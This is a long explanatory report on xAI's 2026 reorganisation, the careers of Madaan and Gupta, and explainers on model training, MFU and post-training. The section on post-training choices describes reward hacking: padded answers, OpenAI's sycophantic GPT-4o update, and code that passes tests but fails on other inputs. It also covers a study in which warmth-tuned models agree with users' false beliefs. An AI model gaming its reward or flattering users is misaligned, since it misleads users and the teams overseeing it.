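Under Musk's February plan, Madaan was "expected to lead" work on Grok's main model and voice, according to *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star. If he did lead this work, it was for no more than about eight weeks.

Nicolls then divided the job, giving Milich and Ginsberg the main chatbot and voice products, and Chaplot and Gupta the two main stages of training the underlying model. Madaan's responsibility shifted from one model to tools that every model team would use. He probably lost some control over what Grok could do, and his work became less visible outside the company.

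Reuters also reported that Manuel Kroiss, one of the founders, was in charge of coding models and machine learning infrastructure, so he was probably Madaan's predecessor in the April job. If Kroiss also ran pre-training, as Business Insider reported, then Chaplot, Li and Madaan each took over part of his work.

### Self-Refine and AutoMix

Kanchwala's profile mentioned Madaan's research on "self-feedback" and on mixing language models. The first is Self-Refine, a 2023 method on which he was the lead author. On GitHub, Madaan summarises it as a model giving feedback on its own work and using that feedback to improve it. It works like this:

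1. The model drafts an answer.
2. The same model reads the draft and writes specific criticism.
3. It revises the draft in response.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, up to four times, or stops earlier if it finds nothing more to fix.

The model needs no extra training for this. Madaan and his colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks: replying in a conversation, reversing the sentiment of a review, making code faster, making code easier to read, inventing acronyms, writing text that includes a long list of given words, and solving maths problems. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

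The gains behind that average varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6% for conversation, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% for maths. A reply can nearly always be friendlier or more detailed, so almost any criticism helps. To improve a wrong maths answer, the model has to find the mistake, but ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. The gains in maths were larger when the researchers told the model which answers were wrong.

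Jie Huang and colleagues examined this problem later in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems without telling it whether they were right. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. They also criticised Self-Refine's word-list task, because the first prompt had not clearly required the text to include every word. When they added that requirement, a single draft scored higher than the revised ones had.

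In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program marked each final answer during training, which gave the model the outside feedback that GPT-4 had lacked. The model learned to write long solutions in which it often went back and corrected itself, and its score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Leading models now do much of this revision without a separate prompt, so Self-Refine is mainly of historical interest.

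Madaan developed AutoMix with Pranjal Aggarwal and others to reduce the cost of using language models. A small, cheap model answers a question about a passage, then checks its answer against the passage several times because a single check is unreliable. A separate component called a router uses the number of checks passed to decide whether to keep the answer or send the question to a larger model.

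Suppose an answer from the small model costs 1 unit, checking it costs 1 more, and an answer from the large model costs 50. If the router sends 40% of the questions to the large model, the average cost is 2 + 0.4 × 50 = 22 units, compared with 50 for always using the large model. The researchers reported cutting costs by more than half with comparable performance. AI companies still have good reason to route easy questions to cheaper models, though the models in the paper are long out of date.

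The two methods are good evidence that Madaan understood how language models fail, but rather weak evidence that he could run a model factory, since neither involves training a model on a large cluster. His two years at xAI probably mattered more, because he already knew the company's code and the people who used it.

### What a model factory does

"Model factory" has no standard meaning. Poolside, a start-up that trains its own models, uses the same name for its internal platform and has published much more about its model factory than xAI has about its own. Poolside's *The Model Factory* describes a system that automatically mixes data, runs experiments, and trains and tests models. The company says that experiments which once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour, though this is a promotional claim. The aim is to let researchers describe the model they want to train and leave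 the routine work to software.

The work starts with **data pipelines**, chains of programs that turn raw material into training data. They extract text from web pages and documents, remove duplicates and rubbish, split the text into tokens and mix the sources in the proportions researchers have chosen. They must also deliver the tokens fast enough to keep the chips busy.

At xAI, some of this was probably Monson's job. According to xAI's job advert *Data Engineer*, the data team's task was to build pipelines that turn raw inputs into training data, so Madaan's share may have been getting the finished data to the chips.

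A **scheduler** then decides which training jobs run on which chips, and when. This matters because researchers try out many small models before they commit to a large one. For example, they may want to find the best batch size, which is the amount of data the model processes between parameter updates. Large batches keep the chips busier but can produce a worse model. According to Rowell and Kant's *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, an engineer at Poolside writes a short program that generates a configuration for each batch size. The factory stores each configuration with the code that produced it, finds chips, starts the runs and collects the results. Poolside regularly runs hundreds of experiments over a weekend this way.

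If one model turns out better than another, researchers need the stored records to know exactly which data, settings and version of the code produced it. Otherwise they may credit the wrong change, or fail to reproduce the result at full size.

The factory also includes the **training code** that divides a model's work among thousands of chips. One method gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different data, then combines the groups' updates to the model. Another splits the model so that each chip holds only some layers or parts of layers. Large runs use both, and the chips constantly exchange results. xAI was recruiting for this kind of work. *Hardcore Engineer*, aijobs.app's copy of an xAI advert for pre-training infrastructure, lists the work as building distributed training systems, improving the use of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and making tools for the rest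 of the team.

### Checkpoints and recovery

A single faulty chip can stop a large run, so the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, the run has to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk on training at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) allotted about 30 minutes to getting a run started and 60 to keeping it running.

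Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* puts the average time between failures at 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for 16,384. If that trend continued, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 40 minutes, or every 18 minutes if failures rose in direct proportion to the number of chips above 16,384.

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If *c* is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *t* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures, the share of time lost is roughly:

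L = c/t + t/(2M)

The first part is the time spent saving. The second is the time spent repeating work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when t = √(2cM).

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applied this kind of model to Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024. Saving a checkpoint took 2.5 seconds, and the best interval between saves was four minutes, which implies a failure about every 3.2 hours. The share of training time lost is 2.5/240 + 240/23,040, or about 2.1%. A company with slow checkpoints or manual restarts would lose much more.

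Poolside used to restart failed runs by hand, and its first model took weeks of near-constant supervision. It now tests machines before a run and replaces faulty ones automatically. In an example from Rowell and Kant, a recovery program acts after training has stalled for ten minutes. The system sends engineers a gentle alert after thirty minutes without new measurements, and an urgent one if training still hasn't recovered after, say, an hour. Poolside had about 10,000 GPUs, so xAI would have needed at least as much automation.

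xAI had worked on this problem since its first Grok model in 2023. It compared training to a freight train, in which one derailed carriage drags the rest off the tracks, and said its software kept the chips working efficiently despite unreliable hardware. That makes its poor performance in 2026 more surprising, though it had far fewer chips to manage in 2023.

### Evaluation and release

Checkpoints are also useful for evaluation. Poolside's factory can test a model every few hundred training steps, starting the tests automatically when a new checkpoint arrives. The tests run separately, so they can wait if the cluster is busy. They may show, for instance, that a model is getting worse at coding while its average loss on all text is still falling.

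Before **release**, engineers have to move the model from the training software to the software that serves users. The two programs may do the same calculations differently, and a small error can damage the answers. Poolside checks that their results match. Other common steps are safety tests, a trial with a small number of users and a way to return to the old model if something goes wrong. Business Insider described Madaan's job as developing and improving models, so the last of these steps may have belonged to Milich and Ginsberg's product team.

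### "Embarrassingly low"

When Nicolls called xAI's training performance "embarrassingly low", he was probably referring to model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. This is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own training computation. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform.) A common approximation is:

MFU = 6ND / (CPT)

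N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, C the number of chips, P the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and T the training time in seconds. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model like Mixtral, N includes only the parameters active for each token.

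Training a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If 100,000 chips each ran at a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would do 10²⁰ a second and finish in 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. At an MFU of 40%, the run would take 1.7 days, and at 11% it would take 6.3 days. A run that takes three months at 40% would take nearly eleven months at 11%.

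The 11% figure comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which cited a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. This was apparently the April memo, since the article credited Business Insider with reporting on it earlier. Business Insider's story included the words "embarrassingly low" and the plan for a significant improvement within two months, but no percentage.

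The older 35–45% range that other outlets compared with xAI's figure appears in the prospectus of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. CoreWeave later attributed the same range to a report by Signal65, a technology research firm. CoreWeave sells itself as more efficient than its rivals, so it had a reason to choose a low figure for them. But a researcher at a rival of xAI told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, which suggests the range is about right.

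The 50% target has the weakest support. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, which is based on The Information's article, gives no timeframe for it. King of Computer Media reported in *xAI’s Colossus 1 supercomputer was only running at 11% utilization* (2026) that the memo set the target for "the next few months". Neither outlet claimed to have seen the memo. A rise from 11% to 50% in two months would have put xAI well above most of the industry, so either the target was extremely ambitious or the two deadlines were for different things.

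Mujtaba also misread MFU when he wrote that xAI was using only 11% of its GPUs, the equivalent of about 60,000. MFU doesn't measure how many chips are switched on. All of xAI's chips could have been running, but waiting most of the time for data or for results from other chips.

His comparison with Google at 46% and Meta at 43% may also mix two different measures. Those numbers match what the companies published for particular training runs, Google's for PaLM in 2022 and the top of Meta's range for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The Information's figure may have covered all of xAI's chips, including idle ones. Its article partly blamed "bursty" work, in which researchers use many chips and then stop to study the results. If xAI's runs reached 35% but only a third of its chips were training at any time, the overall figure would be about 12%. Nicolls's phrase "training performance" suggests that the runs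 themselves were slow, so slow runs and idle chips may both have contributed.

### Whose job was it to fix?

Business Insider placed Nicolls's remark under the compute team, which Daniel Dueri led, so Dueri was the person most directly responsible for the two-month improvement. But several causes of low MFU were at least partly in Madaan's area. The last column below is an inference from the job descriptions, since Nicolls's detailed instructions are not public.

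| Cause | Effect on training | Who could probably fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chips or network equipment | The run stops or slows down | Dueri |
| Poor division of the model among chips | Chips wait for one another's results | Madaan and Dueri |
| Slow data pipeline | Chips wait for tokens | Madaan and Monson |
| Slow checkpoints or restarts | Chips wait or repeat work | Madaan and Dueri |
| Poor scheduling | Chips sit idle between jobs | Madaan |
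| A model design that suits the chips badly | More time spent moving data than calculating | Chaplot |

The data pipeline alone could have been a serious problem. The hypothetical run above would need about 18 million tokens a second at 11% MFU and 67 million at 40%, so a pipeline that kept up at the lower rate might not keep up at the higher one. Failures are less likely to explain most of the gap, because Epoch AI estimated that checkpoints and recovery lowered MFU by only about one percentage point in Meta's run.

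By late May, Musk was promising a different solution, new training software that he said the company had nearly finished, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026). Engineers had written it mostly in the programming language C and designed it for a specific cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Musk planned to use it for Grok 5, and said it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's training framework, on very large jobs.

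xAI had built its early training software on JAX. If that software was still responsible for the 11%, a tenfold improvement on the same chips and at the same numerical precision would mean an MFU of 110%, which is impossible. Musk may have been comparing the new software with a slower setup, or with JAX on one unusually difficult task. Training software of this kind fits Madaan's April job better than anyone else's, but Tesla North did not name the engineers who wrote it, so it is unclear whether he had any part in it.

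## Who is Aditya Gupta, and what does leading post-training involve?

Before joining xAI, Aditya Gupta spent most of his career helping computers understand what people say to them. He has a degree in mathematics and computing from IIT Guwahati and a master's in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin. He worked on Google Assistant and Bard at Google from July 2019 to May 2023. He then worked at Essential AI from June 2023 to December 2024 and joined xAI in January 2025.

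Kanchwala gives those job dates. Weekday's *Aditya Gupta*, a profile on a recruitment site, dates his degrees to 2017 and 2019. It also lists research internships at Adobe in Bangalore and at Google, where he worked on advertising in Google Maps, followed by three successive grades at Google, ending with senior software engineer. The two accounts agree, but both probably draw on LinkedIn, so their agreement is weak evidence.

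His work on Bard is the most relevant part of this record, because a chatbot needs extensive post-training. But Google opened Bard to the public only in March 2023, two months before he left. Essential AI is a start-up co-founded by Ashish Vaswani, the first-named author of the paper that introduced the transformer. Weekday gives Gupta's title there as "Member of Technical Staff", which could cover almost any research or engineering. Nothing public shows him in charge of post-training before April 2026, so Nicolls was probably relying on what Gupta had done in fifteen months at xAI.

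### Which papers are his?

Several researchers share his name. The *Aditya Gupta* author page in the ACL Anthology, a catalogue of language research, mixes their work together. Its papers on judging personality from video and on detecting emotions in text are probably by other people.

Greg Durrett, who taught computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, lists an Aditya Gupta among his master's students of 2019. Gupta and Durrett wrote two papers that year on tracking what happens to things described in a text, such as the ingredients in a recipe. *Disfl-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021) has an Aditya Gupta at Google Assistant as its first author. His co-author Jiacheng Xu was one of Durrett's PhD students. The employer, dates and university all fit, so this is very likely the same man, though the connection isn't explicit in any of these sources.

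He had probably worked with Madaan too. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), the method for sending hard questions to a larger model, lists an Aditya Gupta as a co-author. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models could act on what they inferred about other people's beliefs, also lists him. Both papers came out five months after Gupta left Google, but they share two Google co-authors with *Disfl-QA*, and research often takes that long to appear.

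### Questions that change halfway through

People often correct themselves as they speak, for example by asking "Which country is Norse, no wait, Normandy in?" *Disfl-QA* tests whether a model can still answer such questions correctly. When Gupta and colleagues gave Google's T5 language model a question like this, it answered "Denmark" instead of "France".

They started with questions about Wikipedia passages from an existing test, including some that the passage could not answer. Language experts then rewrote each question to include a false start or a correction, using other details from the passage as distractions. They could not just add "um" or "uh", which software can easily remove. Each question took about two and a half minutes, and all 11,825 took nearly 500 hours. A second group checked the results and found that 96% kept the original meaning and 88.5% sounded natural. The experts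 then revised the questions that failed.

The table scores T5 out of 100 on how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct answers. The model also had to identify questions that had no answer.

| Questions and extra training | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 91.4 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Rewritten questions, no extra training | 35.3 | 90.1 | 61.6 |
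| Rewritten, after training on computer-generated corrections | 78.9 | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| Rewritten, after training on 7,182 human-written ones | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

Most of the fall came from T5 wrongly labelling questions as unanswerable, which it did 1,091 times with the rewritten questions and 71 times with the originals. Training on only a quarter of the human-written examples, about 1,800, brought the overall score to 83.7, slightly higher than with the computer-generated ones.

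Gupta was also the second author of *TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). In this test, a time expression is removed from a conversation and the model has to choose the two sensible replacements out of four. The best model scored 23 percentage points below humans. Both tests are now old, but building them involved finding out where a model fails and deciding what data would fix it, which a post-training lead still has to do.

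### From base model to assistant

*The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT* (Zhou, 2026) credits post-training with making ChatGPT so much better than GPT-3. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods.

**Supervised fine-tuning** usually comes first. The team collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches it the form of a useful reply quite quickly. But the model mostly sees good answers, so it gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

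The second method is **learning from human preferences**. It is easier to say which of two poems is better than to write a good one, so people compare pairs of answers. The team uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

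A lead of one point means a 73% chance. The language model then practises producing answers that the reward model scores highly.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the reward model with a check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. The language model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Laboratories typically run several rounds of post-training, using the improved model to generate new attempts and examples.

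### Reward and drift

In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the team usually wants more reward without changing the model too much. A common objective is to maximise:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began.
- x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- E means the average over prompts and answers.
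- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. For one prompt it is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].
- β sets the price of that movement.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. A earns a reward of 0, B earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5.

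| Chance of giving B | Average reward | Penalty for drift | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The best model gives B about 65% of the time. Always giving B is no better than leaving the model alone, because the penalty cancels the extra reward. If β were 0.1, the best model would give B more than 99.9% of the time.

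How strongly to penalise a model for moving away from its starting point depends on how far the team trusts the reward. A reward model only estimates what people like, and it becomes less reliable as the answers get stranger, which is a good reason to stay close to the starting model. When a maths answer can be checked reliably, moving away is less risky, and some laboratories drop the penalty altogether.

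### What xAI has published about Grok

xAI was an early enthusiast for using a lot of computing power at this stage. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published in February, the company credited "large scale reinforcement learning" with teaching the model to think for seconds or minutes, correct errors and try alternatives. Gupta had joined only the month before.

Grok 4 followed in July. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its Colossus cluster, with changes that made training six times as efficient. It also expanded its set of problems with checkable answers from mainly maths and coding to many other subjects, and trained the model to search the web and run code.

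Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Grok 4 had ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. xAI's announcement gave no percentage, but if "pretraining scale" means as much computation as pretraining, reinforcement learning would have taken about half of Grok 4's training computation.

At the launch, Musk said xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, according to R&D World. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures if he meant all training. Suppose pre-training used 1 unit of compute for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and reinforcement learning used 0.1 for Grok 3 and 1 for Grok 4. The total would rise from 1.1 to 2, less than double. The second tenfold increase makes more sense as a figure for reinforcement learning alone.

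Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba spoke about the same work at the launch, but both had left by the time Gupta took charge of it. xAI has not described Gupta's contribution to Grok 3 or Grok 4 in its announcements, so it would be a mistake to credit him with either model's results.

The company has published less about the 2026 models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", but does not explain how the company balanced the two. Cursor, which trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, wrote that the model had a longer reinforcement learning run than Grok 4.6, with more weight on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model, so it is hard to tell how much the longer run helped.

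In November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), the company had rewritten the software for this stage in C and C++ and extensively revised its fine-tuning examples. Musk said the model's scores were rising but it did not yet impress him.

Outsiders know even less about the data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored xAI 0 on disclosing how it acquired its training data, a category that includes paying people to write or label examples.

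### The difficult choices

A post-training lead has to decide what to reward, and **a model may learn to earn the reward without doing what the team wanted**. If people tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the model may learn to pad. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training on tasks with checkable results reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a model can write code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

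Beibin Li was responsible for post-training for Grok Code, so Gupta's share presumably included more tasks where people disagree about the right answer, such as advice, writing and conversation.

**Improving one quality can also damage another.** Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher fine-tuned five language models to give warmer answers. Their 2025 paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, compares these models with the originals on tasks including factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

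The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a team that checked only those would have missed the damage. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect may be larger or smaller with reinforcement learning. But a lead who wants a friendlier chatbot still needs to test its accuracy in friendly conversations as well as on benchmarks.

The *Disfl-QA* experiments had produced a milder version of this. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5 on 5% of their human-written examples, it got better at answerable questions, but its score on unanswerable ones fell from 90.1 to 82.0. With all the examples, that score rose to 86.5. The original 90.1 was partly misleading, because a model that refuses too often will do well on questions it should refuse.

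Post-training depends on other teams' work. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally. If a base model solves a problem one time in ten, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and most batches give the model nothing to learn from. Gupta could make the problems easier, run more attempts or add worked examples, but a stronger base model had to come from Chaplot.

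He also needed good examples and judgements from people, which Diego Pasini's human-data team supplied at xAI. The *Disfl-QA* raters needed only a passage and a few minutes per question, but judging a long answer about physics or tax law takes an expert and much more time. The model also learns any mistakes the expert makes.

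## How did the appointments fit Musk's plan to rebuild xAI?

On 12 March 2026, about four weeks before Nicolls's memo, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he also compared the rebuilding with an earlier one at Tesla. He does not seem to have published a plan, so his and his managers' actions that spring are the best guide to what he meant.

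### What the rebuilding consisted of

Before the post, Musk had already sent what the Financial Times called "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and they dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate. This comes from The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report. Il Sole 24 Ore added that the audit focused on the quality of the training data, which people at the company apparently saw as one reason its coding tools were late.

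An experienced engineer from another company can tell whether code is sloppy or a dataset is full of duplicates. Judging a researcher in a few weeks is harder, because a good experiment can still fail. But Tesla trains its own driving models, so some of the auditors may have known the subject well.

xAI also cut jobs. It shed dozens of employees between February and early April, Business Insider reported, including parts of the teams working on Grok Imagine and the agent project Macrohard, and later several recruiters.

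Meanwhile, Musk was trying to hire. He apologised on X to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down or refused to interview, and he and a colleague reviewed old applications. Recruiters contacted rejected candidates, often offering better pay than before. This was reasonable and took little effort, since someone too inexperienced for xAI in 2024 might have been a strong candidate by 2026. It also suggests that the company was short of applicants it wanted. The Sun Daily reported that researchers were still leaving because of burnout or better offers elsewhere.

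Cutting recruiters during the rebuild seems odd. SpaceX's recruiters may have taken over their work, since a SpaceX executive was already running xAI's human resources.

The best-known hires were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who joined from Cursor on the day of Musk's post. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, and its AI coding tool was popular with the developers xAI wanted as customers.

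### Why coding came first

Musk said at a conference that same week that "Grok is currently behind in coding," according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. xAI staff had told the Financial Times that Grok trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, on benchmarks.

Quiroz-Gutierrez put the market for coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025 and cited a forecast of $22.2 billion for 2030, which is growth of about 24% a year. Cursor's valuation was nearly four times the size of the 2025 market, so its investors must have expected either faster growth than that or a very large share of the market.

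Two weeks after the April memo, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, and that some people inside xAI were using Claude to write code. The sources were anonymous, and Bloomberg's opening account gives no numbers. In one way this is still better evidence than a benchmark, because these engineers had good reason to prefer their employer's product and used something else. xAI also lost the complaints and usage data that its own staff would have produced by using Grok.

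xAI even used Claude to train its coding models. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarised a report by The Information, xAI spent months on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic withdrew xAI's official access in January, but engineers carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI.

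Distillation can quickly improve a weak model because a stronger model supplies worked solutions that people would otherwise have to write. But it is a poor way to overtake the stronger model, because the weaker one mostly learns what the stronger one can already do and may copy its mistakes. It also leaves the weaker model's owner dependent on a rival. The loss of official access in January may have made xAI's shortage of good coding data more obvious by the time of the audit, though neither The Decoder nor Il Sole 24 Ore makes that connection.

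A Bloomberg report from after SpaceX's listing described many teams as concentrating on catching up with Claude, according to a short summary in LNT's *Chaos at xAI… Just as Elon Musk Needs Investors to Believe*. They treated each major Anthropic update as the new standard for Grok, and some of their Slack channels had Claude in the name. LNT does not say who set this goal, but Nicolls was running the company, and the goal fits his statement in April that xAI was "clearly behind".

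Catching up with Claude was a clear goal because a team could give both models the same programming tasks and count how many each completed. But Anthropic kept releasing better versions, so xAI had to improve faster than Anthropic to close the gap. The goal also gave researchers little reason to try something Claude could not do. One of the former employees who spoke to Field in February had already complained that xAI avoided untried ideas.

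### Where the three men fitted

Chaplot was the outside hire and arrived in the same week as Milich and Ginsberg. His best-known work was not mainly about coding, but a better base model would have improved Grok's coding along with everything else.

Chaplot may have been replacing Guodong Zhang rather than Manuel Kroiss. Il Sole 24 Ore described Zhang, the co-founder who announced his exit on 12 March, as head of pre-training for Grok, but The Sun Daily called him head of the Imagine team, and Business Insider said Kroiss led pre-training. If Il Sole 24 Ore is right, the timing makes more sense, because Chaplot announced his move within two days of Zhang's exit and well before the news about Kroiss. Either way, the person in charge of pre-training had probably left that month.

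Madaan and Gupta provided continuity. Both had been at xAI for more than a year, and the auditors had presumably reviewed and approved their work. Both had also helped to build the company that Musk said was not built right, so their promotion, or at least retention, is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "from the foundations up". Musk and Nicolls apparently thought some of the old staff and their work were worth keeping. Running the training systems without anyone who knew them would also have been very hard.

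The SpaceX managers got the areas where Musk and Nicolls had found the clearest faults. Monson got the data, which the audit had criticised, and Dueri got the computing systems, which Nicolls criticised. Li got post-training for code. So although Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta had important jobs, other people were directly responsible for fixing most of the problems that had prompted the rebuilding. Of the three, Madaan worked most closely on these problems, because his tools affected how well the chips worked.

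Musk drew executives from Tesla, Starlink, his brain-implant company Neuralink and his network of investors to rebuild xAI, according to AllMind AI's *Musk Turns to Loyalists to Rebuild xAI Ahead of SpaceX IPO*, a summary of another Bloomberg report. A researcher like Chaplot was unusual among so many people Musk already knew.

### From products to stages of training

In February Musk had divided xAI into four areas by product. By the time of Nicolls's memo, three of the four leaders had left, and Nicolls gave the fourth a different job.

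| February area | February leader | By mid-April | April leaders of related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's main model and voice | Madaan | Moved to model factory | Chaplot and Gupta (training); Milich and Ginsberg (product) |
| Coding | Kroiss | Left | Li (post-training) |
| Imagine | Zhang | Left | Jia and Zhu (training); Milich and Ginsberg (product) |
| Macrohard | Pohlen | Left | None named |

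Organising by product lets one person follow a problem all the way through. If Grok writes bad code, the head of coding can change the data, the training or the product without asking another department. But four product teams may build four versions of the same tools, and they will all want the same chips. It is also unclear who should decide what goes into a base model they all use.

Organising by stage solves the last problem by making one person responsible for the base model, but it creates another. In April, Grok's coding ability depended on five leaders, for data, pre-training, post-training, chips and tools, while the coding product itself had no named leader. Milich and Ginsberg, who came from Cursor, were probably involved in it, but Business Insider did not list it among their responsibilities.

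xAI's most urgent problem therefore crossed more boundaries in April than it had on paper in February. Someone above the team leaders had to settle their disagreements. That could have been Nicolls, and if he couldn't or wouldn't do it, it would have been Musk.

### The case that Nicolls repaired something

On the more favourable reading, xAI struggled because one man was trying to run it, and Nicolls fixed this by putting someone in charge of each part of the work.

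Good evidence supports the first half of that. Musk at times had dozens of people reporting to him while he was also running Tesla and SpaceX. If he had 40 direct reports and spent 20 hours a week on xAI, he could have given each an average of at most half an hour a week. Business Insider's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* described a huge group chat that was active at all hours, engineers being moved between jobs, and "war rooms" in which staff worked intensively on one problem. One current or former employee called it a constant "fire drill".

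Responsibilities also seem to have been unclear. Zhang told colleagues that he was leaving after being blamed for problems with the coding product and losing his main duties, according to The Sun Daily. Yet Musk's February plan had put Kroiss in charge of coding. Zhang may have taken it over since then, or he may have run pre-training and Musk blamed the base model. Or perhaps nobody was sure who was responsible. Three news outlets disagreed about what Zhang and Kroiss did, which is some evidence of confusion within xAI, though the reporters may have made mistakes.

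A named head for each stage would have helped with this. Pre-training in particular needs someone who can protect a run from late changes for months, because a model half-trained under one set of priorities is not much use under another. Such a head might have saved xAI a lot of computing time.

Nicolls also changed the jobs themselves. To fill the vacancies, he could have named new heads of coding, Imagine and Macrohard and left Madaan where he was. The different jobs suggest that he had thought about why the old arrangement was failing.

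The group went on to release Grok 4.5 in July, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release of its successor on 12 August. These releases are only weak evidence that the April structure worked, because Chaplot had left by early May and SpaceX had brought in Cursor by the second release. xAI had also released models regularly when Musk was managing everyone himself.

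### The case that little changed

A sceptic would say that Nicolls had to put somebody in charge after so many people had left, and that the new leaders could not make the most important decisions.

Three of February's four leaders had gone, along with whoever had been running pre-training, so Nicolls needed to put someone in charge of their work. But new titles did not add staff. According to The Decoder, the pre-training team later shrank to fewer than five people, and four leaders of Grok Code left within months. With so few people in pre-training, hiring enough people to do the work matters more than who leads the team. One employee also accidentally deleted important training data, losing two or three weeks of work.

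There is better evidence that Musk stayed involved than that he delegated. Business Insider reported in *The pressure is ramping up* that leadership roles had narrowed as he became more involved. However, the article covers a six-month period and appeared before SpaceX's listing in June, so some or all of what it describes may have happened before Nicolls's memo.

In July, after the April appointments, Musk told Tesla employees to use Grok "when possible" and asked the company's engineers to email him their opinions of the model, according to Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok*. In November he renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Asking for feedback and making a sarcastic joke don't necessarily take decisions away from managers, but both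 are examples of the direct style of management that the April structure might have reduced.

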